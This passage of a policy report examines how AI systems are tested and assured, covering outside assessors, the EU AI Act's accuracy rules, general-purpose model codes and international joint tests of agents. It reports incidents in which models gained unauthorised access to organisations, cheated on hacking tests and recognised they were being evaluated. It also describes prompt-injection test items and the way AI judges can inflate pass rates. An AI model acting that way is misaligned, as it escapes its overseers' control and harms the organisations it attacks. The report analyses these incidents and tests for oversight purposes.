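| Who tests | An outside firm, as a condition of the pilot | The hospital's own team or supplier, with an outside audit possible for high-risk systems |
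| Possible metrics | Reports with a wrong fact; follow-up advice that differs from a specialist's | The same, plus differences between patient groups, response time and others |
| Who sets the threshold | The hospital | The hospital |
| What comes out | Test results for the hospital, and a public report on methods | A risk register, an impact assessment and test records |

Neither route certifies that the tool is safe. In Britain, a tool that recommends follow-up for individual patients might also count as a medical device and have to meet separate legal requirements.

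Suppose the hospital decides that at most 2% of summaries may contain a wrong fact. An outside firm compares 300 summaries with the original reports and finds errors in three. The error rate is 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. The tool passes if the hospital considers only the estimate, but fails if the upper end of the interval must also be below 2%. With eight errors in 800 summaries, the upper end would be just below 2%, and the tool would pass under either rule. At ten minutes each, checking 800 summaries would take a specialist more than 130 hours, which is why testers want AI judges to do part of the work.

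Even a good result would not show how many of the tool's errors doctors catch. Doctors who check every summary against the original report will catch most errors but save little time, and if they come to trust the tool, they may catch almost none. To measure this, the hospital would have to plant some errors in a trial and count how many its doctors notice.

### Whether an assurance process finds real problems

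There is little direct evidence of how well third-party assurance works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a complete assurance process and tried it on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large company, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing support.

Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from an audit. An audit judges a system's results, usually after launch, and looks for failures to comply with rules. Assurance also examines how people built the system, can begin before launch and aims to improve it. Their process has four parts:

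| Part | How it might work for the hospital tool |
|---|---|
| A matrix of responsibilities | Shows who must retest the tool when the supplier updates the model |
| Interview questions | Ask managers, developers, doctors and patients what they did or experienced |
| A maturity matrix | Rates the hospital's testing against good practice |
| A report template | Lists the findings and recommends changes |

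The process revealed problems specific to each system, and six experts the team interviewed were generally positive about it. Kim and colleagues call this early evidence that the process is effective. But they define effectiveness as requiring a causal link between using the process and getting the desired result, and two trials run by the designers without a comparison group can't establish one. Any careful outsider who spent weeks asking questions might have found the same problems.

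Kim and colleagues acknowledge that larger and longer studies are needed, and they don't claim that better procedures cause better outcomes. A stronger test would give several teams the same system with known faults, have half the teams use the process, and count the faults each team finds.

A law that requires outside checks can also achieve little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave. An employer that passes such a narrow audit may look safer than it is. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public.

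### How much access an assessor needs

British assessors complain that clients won't give them enough access. According to DSIT, the access they need ranges from documents alone to the inner workings of a model. One reason clients refuse is security, which could be addressed by a secure environment where assessors can run tests without taking a copy of the model. The AI Security Institute has piloted such an environment with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

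For the hospital tool, an assessor could estimate the error rate from the reports and summaries alone. Finding the cause of the errors would require access to the prompt and the intermediate steps. Assessing the most capable models requires even deeper access, because some of the danger arises before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that a model may recognise a test and that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models. It wants "embedded" evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo is an evaluator seeking such work, but this doesn't affect its argument about timing.

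OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Access alone doesn't produce a measurement. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how companies' promises of access can lead to useful results. An assessor could spend a month inside a company and publish only a general impression, while another with 800 summaries and a clear definition of failure could publish an error rate. An assessor's report needs the same details as any other reliability claim, plus a note of what the company withheld.

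### Who chooses and pays the assessor

CDT (2025) describes a trade-off between independence and access. A company's own staff can examine a system most thoroughly, while outsiders are more credible because they have less to gain from a good result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests by AI companies or by vendors they choose. This is overstated, since Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models and publishes results. But most paid assurance works this way, and in Singapore's pilot some companies picked their own testers.

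A company can make its tool look more reliable by choosing which tester's result to publish, even if every tester is honest. Suppose 2% of a tool's summaries contain errors, and the company hires five firms to check 300 summaries each. Some firms will find fewer errors than others by chance. If the company publishes only the lowest error rate, that rate will average about 1.1%. Requiring companies to disclose every assessment they commission would expose this.

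Dishonesty or fear of losing work would make matters worse. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. It also states that evaluators should control what they publish and should disclose their methods and the terms of their access.

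Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers, and it can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back. These gaps justify tighter rules, such as a waiting period before an evaluator may join a company it has tested. They aren't evidence that any evaluator has changed a finding, so Bak-Coleman's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" goes further than the argument supports. The hope of being invited back is the hardest problem to solve because it exists whenever the company decides who gets access. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, which could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test.

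### Competence and pass marks

An independent assessor can still be incompetent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of AI evaluation as well as its independence, and Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that assessors need to earn trust in their competence and impartiality. Britain has no agreed way for assessors to demonstrate either. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because they find outside courses expensive or impractical.

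Laboratories in other fields use a more direct check called proficiency testing. An organiser sends each laboratory the same sample, whose contents it already knows, and compares the answers. NPL could do this with AI by sending assurance firms a summarising tool with 50 planted errors. If one firm found 45 and another found 20, customers would learn more from those results than from a list of each firm's qualifications.

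Even competent assessments are hard to use because there are no agreed pass marks. IMDA's Starter Kit, like NIST's framework, lets each organisation set its own thresholds, so an assessor checks the system against the claims its client chose to make.

Hospitals could agree on a shared error threshold for summarising tools. Doctors also make mistakes when they summarise reports, so their error rate is an obvious baseline, as human drivers' is for Waymo. An assessor could have specialists check summaries without knowing whether a doctor or the tool wrote them, then publish both error rates. Hospitals would still have to weigh errors by severity, since a missed tumour matters more than a misspelt name.

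## Accuracy and robustness requirements in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes measurement a legal duty for companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers), whereas the American, British and Singaporean programmes are voluntary. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that need safety checks under other EU laws.

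### What Article 15 requires

The rules on accuracy and robustness are in Article 15. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the text, contains these main duties:

- Systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life.
- The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by which metrics.
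- Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies.
- They must resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, for instance with poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes.

The article sets no numerical thresholds. One of the law's explanatory recitals adds only that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Their wording is also uneven. An "appropriate" level leaves room to consider cost, while "as resilient as possible", taken literally, would require every feasible improvement.

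Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, separates yes-or-no checks from those that need judgment. An inspector can easily establish whether a provider documented its error rates and ran robustness tests, but must judge whether the accuracy threshold suits the system's use. It is therefore much easier for a provider to prove that it measured its system than that the result was good enough.

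### The missing standards

Harmonised standards, written mainly by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to provide more precise requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

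Only one standard has reached that stage. The dates below come partly from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from DIN, the German standards body.

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026; in legal effect since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
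| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

The quality management standard EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, not how often its AI system is wrong. It therefore changes little for measurement, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that it "changes everything".

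The standards on accuracy and robustness are the furthest behind. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, still expected one standard, prEN 18229-2, to cover both. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency, and DIN lists robustness as a separate project.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a late standard if the comment stage goes well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave comments from that stage for the next version, so a known fault could remain in a standard that already has legal effect.

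Even with this shortcut, EN 18286 took about a year to get from the comment stage to the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would have to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to take effect before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The drafters can presumably reuse work from the joint standard, but the logging draft reached the comment stage more than 15 months late.

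The finished standard may not set minimum scores either. StandICT.eu describes the planned accuracy standard as terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a standard could include guidance for providers on choosing and reporting a metric, but it could hardly set an error rate that suits both CV screening and medical devices.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as national measurement institutes. It sets no deadline for them and doesn't require providers to use them.

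### The postponement

EU lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also blames delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have applied. Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, from a nonprofit that tracks the law, gives the new dates:

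| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### ETSI's 18 data-quality metrics

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has published formulas, though for data rather than AI systems. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes 18 metrics in four categories: basic quality, such as completeness and duplicates; usability, such as whether the data are up to date; fairness between groups; and privacy. A free tool scores any dataset on all of them.

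ETSI's partners tested the metrics on two datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines scored well, but US census data did not. About 31% of the men in the census data were high earners, compared with about 11% of the women, which the report treats as a warning sign of bias. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals.

The metrics could help a provider find missing, duplicated or outdated records before they affect a system. But they don't measure how well the trained system works, and some results are hard to interpret. For example, the gap in the census data could be an accurate record of what men and women earned. Removing race and sex from the data would improve the privacy score, but the provider could no longer check whether its system works equally well for each group. ETSI's document is a technical report, so following it gives no presumption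 of compliance with the Act.

### What a CV-screening provider must do

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for employers. It tests the software on 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom a panel of recruiters considers suitable after careful study. The table compares two versions with a program that rejects everyone:

| | Rejects everyone | Version A | Version B |
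|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 0 | 150 | 60 |
| Suitable applicants among them | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Suitable applicants who were shortlisted (recall) | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Shortlisted applicants who were suitable (precision) | – | 53% | 83% |

Version B has the highest accuracy, at 94%, but misses half of the suitable applicants. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the "relevant" accuracy metrics but doesn't specify which ones. Employers would learn almost nothing from the 94% figure alone, since a system that rejected every applicant would be 90% accurate.

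The provider also chooses to use the panel's judgment as the standard for a correct decision. If it instead counted a decision as correct whenever it matched an employer's past decision, software that copied the employer's prejudices would score well.

The law leaves similar choices open at each stage:

| Subject | What the provider must do | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and declare it | The metric, the test data and the level |
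| Groups | Document accuracy for the groups on which employers will use the software | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap to accept |
| Robustness | Make the software resilient to errors and faults | Which changes to test, such as unusual layouts or spelling mistakes |
| Security | Protect it against manipulation | Which attacks to try, such as invisible text that tells the software to pick this applicant |
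| Use after sale | Run a monitoring system and follow a plan | Which figures to track, and how often |

Group figures need more test data than the overall figure. Suppose version A shortlists 45 of 50 suitable men and 35 of 50 suitable women. The gap in recall is 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 35. If the test included only five suitable applicants over 60, a single decision would change that group's recall by 20 points. The provider also needs to know applicants' sex, age or ethnicity, and EU law gives data on ethnicity special protection. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias where strictly necessary, and the European Union has extended that permission to others, including employers who use these systems.

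AESIA (2025) has published a non-binding guide for providers to use until the standards are available. It advises them to choose metrics and minimum levels based on their system's purpose, and to document both. One of the guide's examples is an employee-promotion system.

Monitoring is harder than testing because employers rarely interview the people the software rejects. They can see how many shortlisted applicants turn out to be suitable, but not how many suitable ones they missed. With version A, 20 of the 850 rejected applicants are suitable, so an employer who interviewed 100 rejected applicants at random would find only two or three of them. If the software learns from employers' hiring decisions, its training data never include evidence that a rejection was wrong. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops.

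The Commission was going to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission will instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties apply to CV screening.

### Tests of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways.

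Appendix 3 of the chapter requires signatories' tests to have three qualities, shown here for a test of hacking ability:

| Quality | Question | How the test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Did the model's ability produce the result? | The model had seen the answers in training |
| External validity | Does the result hold outside the test? | The test used isolated puzzles, while a real attack takes dozens of steps |
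| Reproducibility | Would another team get the same result? | The report leaves out the model's settings |

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these qualities, along with portability, when no standards for such tests existed. Reproducibility alone would be a big change, since published benchmark results rarely include all the settings needed to repeat them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists practices that may promote all three.

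Signatories must also try hard to bring out what a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this as a rule that testers should match the resources of a likely attacker, for example by giving the model better tools, more computing time or extra training. Weak testing could make a dangerous model look safe, just as weak attacks once made image classifiers look robust.

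Independent evaluators must test the model too, and Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access they should get, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is as safe as one already shown to comply. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this safety comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, which is risky when scores are close to a benchmark's ceiling.

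The Code sets no minimum scores. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says not to expect performance indicators in the final version and strengthens the reporting duties instead. Signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, but such estimates may be too imprecise to settle much. SaferAI's estimates of cyberattack losses, for example, span very wide ranges.

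### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August. The Commission can demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging what the Commission's testers do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

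This is much more access than outside assessors have negotiated with AI companies. To protect independence, the Commission must also consider whether the outside experts it appoints have had a contract with the developer, or any other developer, in at least the previous twelve months.

So far the Commission has only requested information from developers. It sent its first formal requests under the Act after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, both during tests in the summer of 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent the requests after finding the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their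 models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the two companies' replies. The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The counterargument is that they failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers will cover a finished model better than the testing that comes before it.

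The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*).

### Fixed thresholds or context

A law with fixed thresholds would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could compare a provider's result with a number instead of arguing about what "appropriate" means.

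In the CV example, a legal minimum of 75% precision would ban Version A at one employer and allow the same software at another with a larger share of suitable applicants. Version A shortlists 80% of suitable applicants and about 8% of unsuitable ones. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, its precision is 53%. If 300 are suitable, it would shortlist 240 suitable people and about 54 unsuitable ones, for a precision of 82%.

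Thresholds also depend on the kind of harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give leaks of personal data their most severe rating from a 60% leak rate if a user typed in the data, but from 30% if the model memorised the data in training. The threshold for memorised data is lower because nobody knows that their data are at risk.

Even without setting a fixed threshold, regulators could require providers to report every CV screener's recall and precision, overall and by group, with confidence intervals and the share of suitable applicants in the test set. Employers could then compare products, and the reporting rule wouldn't go out of date as the software improved.

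Recruiters' results could also serve as a minimum. If recruiters working at normal speed found 70 of the 100 suitable applicants, version A would beat them on recall and version B would not, though a fair comparison would also count how many unsuitable people the recruiters shortlisted. But providers who write their own tests could meet the minimum by filling them with easy CVs. Tests would need to use a shared set of applicants that providers hadn't seen, which is the sort of benchmark that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage.

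## Measurement gaps across countries and international bodies

Developers usually release an AI model in many countries at once, but each government decides what to test, how to test it and whether to publish the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is trying to make those tests comparable. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but China is not a member.

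The Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and turned to the science of evaluation. Its members have different goals for it. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Britain, which coordinates the Network in 2026, puts more emphasis on trust and adoption.

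### Three joint tests

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint test, a trial run that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led on a single model. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second, which tested two open-weight models with about 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The third and largest, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on hacking.

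*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for Singapore's part of the exercise, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The institutes translated the tasks and the agents' software tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could send real money.

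| Situation | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Retrieve another person's chat history | The agent refuses |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file contains a malicious instruction | The file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | The agent doesn't carry out the instruction, and doesn't refuse the user's request |
| The request is harmless but easy to handle unsafely | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | The agent leaves out the password or asks what to do |

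UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The larger of the two models passed about 57% in its best language, and the smaller about 35%. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversation, the highest pass rate was about 99%.

That drop probably overstates how much more dangerous agents are. The two tests used different models and topics, and passing required competence as well as safety. In the third situation, an agent that couldn't operate a tool failed the task even if it did no harm. The published formula also divides passes by all tasks, including runs that human annotators couldn't judge.

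Two other AI models judged the records of what the agents did, and human annotators then judged the same records. One AI judge disagreed with the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the annotators. If every disagreement in the 23% was an unsafe run that the AI judge passed, a true pass rate of 40% would look like 63%. The real disagreement may be larger, because the annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts and may have deferred to them in doubtful cases.

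In the hacking tests, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models on two sets of security puzzles and then varied the settings. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may be too low. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

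UK AISI warned that this last result might not hold for more capable models, and it did not hold. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve and how fast the leading models seem to improve. So a testing rule that several governments agree on can be out of date within a year.

### What the July 2026 guidance covers and leaves out

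The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks that software runs and scores. It covers the process from choosing a benchmark to finding bugs in the results, and advises evaluators to decide what the result is for, record every setting, begin with small trial runs, keep complete logs and read the transcripts for signs of cheating.

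Its most specific advice concerns prompts. Testers often adjust a prompt until a model does as well as it can. If they adjust it on the same questions they use for the final score, the score partly measures how well the prompt fits those questions. The Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the benchmark for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

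This makes the score fairer but much less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 20% of it is about 40. A model that scores 78% on 40 questions, answering each once, has a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, compared with 6 points on the full set. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with a small benchmark would do better to adjust prompts on fewer questions.

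The guidance leaves out several kinds of test that matter for estimating risk:

| Left out | A question that evaluators would still have |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Does the agent finish a long task safely, and does it do so every time? |
| Safeguard testing | Can an attacker get round the model's refusals? |
| Propensity tests | How likely is the model to deceive someone when it could? |
| Human uplift studies | Can people do more with the model than with a search engine? |
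| Expert capability assessment | Can the model do specialised work at a professional level? |
| Interpretation of results | Is the score good enough? |

Starting with the simplest tests is defensible, since new evaluators will probably run those first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next round will focus on agents, and the Network also refers readers to other work on agents, including the reliability metrics by Rabanser and colleagues. But the guidance leaves out interpretation, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

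Members have written separately about some of the missing subjects. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval. It also argues that evaluators should publish their methods by default but withhold dangerous content, attack techniques and a large share of the test questions. The Network's institutes could keep hidden question sets and run them on new models. Outsiders would then have to trust the institutes' answer keys, as they do with NIST's hidden data.

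### China's pass marks and Japan's evaluation guide

China has gone further than the Network's members in setting numerical thresholds. Its national cybersecurity standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 requirements, a provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and then samples from its question banks:

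| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is a good idea, because it catches a chatbot that passes the others by refusing everything. AILuminate has no such check.

But the pass marks don't account for chance. A chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to 11% of the questions in the bank would still pass the first test about one time in six. Providers also write their own questions, so a 90% score may be much easier to get at one company than at another. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", so the score partly measures how well a chatbot follows political censorship.

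These thresholds mostly cover what a chatbot says, while China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, also covers dangers such as loss of human control. The framework lists risks and countermeasures but sets no pass marks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to set some. In 2025 it tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as hacking and self-replication, using "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. Those models are now old, so the result doesn't apply to current ones.

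Japan's AI Safety Institute took an approach closer to NIST's. Its evaluation guide, first published in September 2024, lists ten things to examine: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk uses, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and whether outsiders can verify the system. The guide is voluntary and suggests questions for evaluating each one. It has no pass marks, so a Japanese company can use it to find out what to test but not whether its results are acceptable.

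### Eight approaches compared

| | What they measure | Who tests | Voluntary or binding | Thresholds | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Abilities of leading models; tasks with hidden data | NIST and developers | Voluntary at federal level | None from NIST | Some |
| European Union | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems; systemic risks of general-purpose models | Providers and outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | No numbers | Providers must declare accuracy to users |
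| United Kingdom | Hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards, influence on people | UK AISI | Voluntary | None | Selected tests and overall trends |
| Singapore | Five risks of chatbot applications; leaks by agents | Companies, testing firms and Singapore AISI | Voluntary | Each company sets its own | Mostly methods |
| China | Banned content, refusals, training data | Providers, with checks by regulators | In effect binding for public chatbots | Yes | Names of registered services, without scores |
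| Japan | Ten aspects of safety | Companies | Voluntary | None | No central collection |
| OECD | Incidents in the news; it also lists others' tools | Outside contributors | Voluntary | None | Catalogue entries and incident counts |
| The Network | Testing methods, through joint tests | Member institutes | Voluntary | None | Yes, though the test of agents hid the models' names |

The American row does not show differences between states. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them define their own thresholds. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in other states and abroad.

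Testing bodies differ as much in what they publish as in how they test. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents two years of testing as an overview of trends. This is useful for seeing where AI is heading, but a hospital choosing between two models needs results for each one. The Network published detailed results from its test of agents but withheld the models' names. That makes sense for a study of methods, but a buyer can't use the results to choose a model.

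### Gaps in the science

Some of these gaps exist because nobody yet knows how to measure the quantity in question, so a new law wouldn't close them. The best-known is that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, either because the scores are too high or because the test conditions are too different from real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) takes this point from the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with the support of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

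Britain's institute, AISI, has encountered both problems. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a high score may mean that a model found a shortcut, not that it could break into a real network. In another experiment, an agent in a closed test environment identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

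More realistic tests should help, but they are expensive and therefore small. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leaked data during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. Even if an agent leaked nothing in all 12, it could still leak data in up to 22% of office tasks, at 95% confidence, assuming the 12 were a random sample of office work.

Severe but rare failures are even harder to measure. During a routine hacking test in 2026, agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The incident shows that this can happen, but not how often. To estimate a rate, analysts would need to define the failure and know how many runs took place.

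*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent, so it separates loss of control from hacking. The document contains ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

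Even with a good definition, testing can rule out only fairly common incidents. After 3,000 runs without one, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000, so a company that ran the same agent a million times a day could have nearly 1,000 incidents daily. For this kind of failure, records from actual use would be far more informative than any test an institute could afford.

Risk may also peak before anyone outside the company can test a model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. Most measures in the table above apply to finished models or to products built on them.

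Evidence on how language affects safety is thin and somewhat contradictory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites evidence that a model's safety training can weaken outside English, especially in languages with little training data or when a prompt mixes languages. But in the joint test of agents, the agents were only slightly safer in English overall, and for some models and risks they were no safer or less safe.

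The joint test was too small to reliably detect modest differences between languages. With 158 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, the pass rates in two languages would have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable, or somewhat less if the analysts compared them task by task. An institute could therefore miss a real difference of five points. The second and third joint tests together covered 11 languages, but not Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese or Bengali, which together have more than a billion speakers.

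The Network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but the July guidance has no procedure for multilingual tests. To run such tests, the institutes had to decide which parts of an agent's tools to translate, such as their names, because programmers in different countries follow different conventions. Native speakers also need to check the results, because one of the two AI judges officially supported only English.

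### Gaps in policy

Other gaps remain because governments haven't used powers or agreements that are available to them. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten such gaps in the United Kingdom. The country has no official definitions of acceptable harm. The government can't require a developer to provide a model for testing, nobody has to report incidents, and no authority can stop a release. UK AISI has tested many leading models, but only because their developers agreed.

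UK AISI doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. It hopes to develop good practice with them first, which could later become formal standards. This order makes sense while measurements are still unreliable. If Parliament had used the joint test to set a pass mark for agents in 2025, the pass mark would have relied on AI judges that were wrong in about a quarter of cases and on computing power limits that soon proved too low for newer models.

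The immaturity of the science of testing is a weaker argument against giving institutes access to models or making companies report incidents. Neither depends on mature tests, and both would provide data that researchers need to improve testing. A company can count how many times its agents ran and how many control incidents occurred without resolving difficult questions about benchmarks. That count might embarrass the company, so the company is unlikely to publish it voluntarily unless its competitors do the same.

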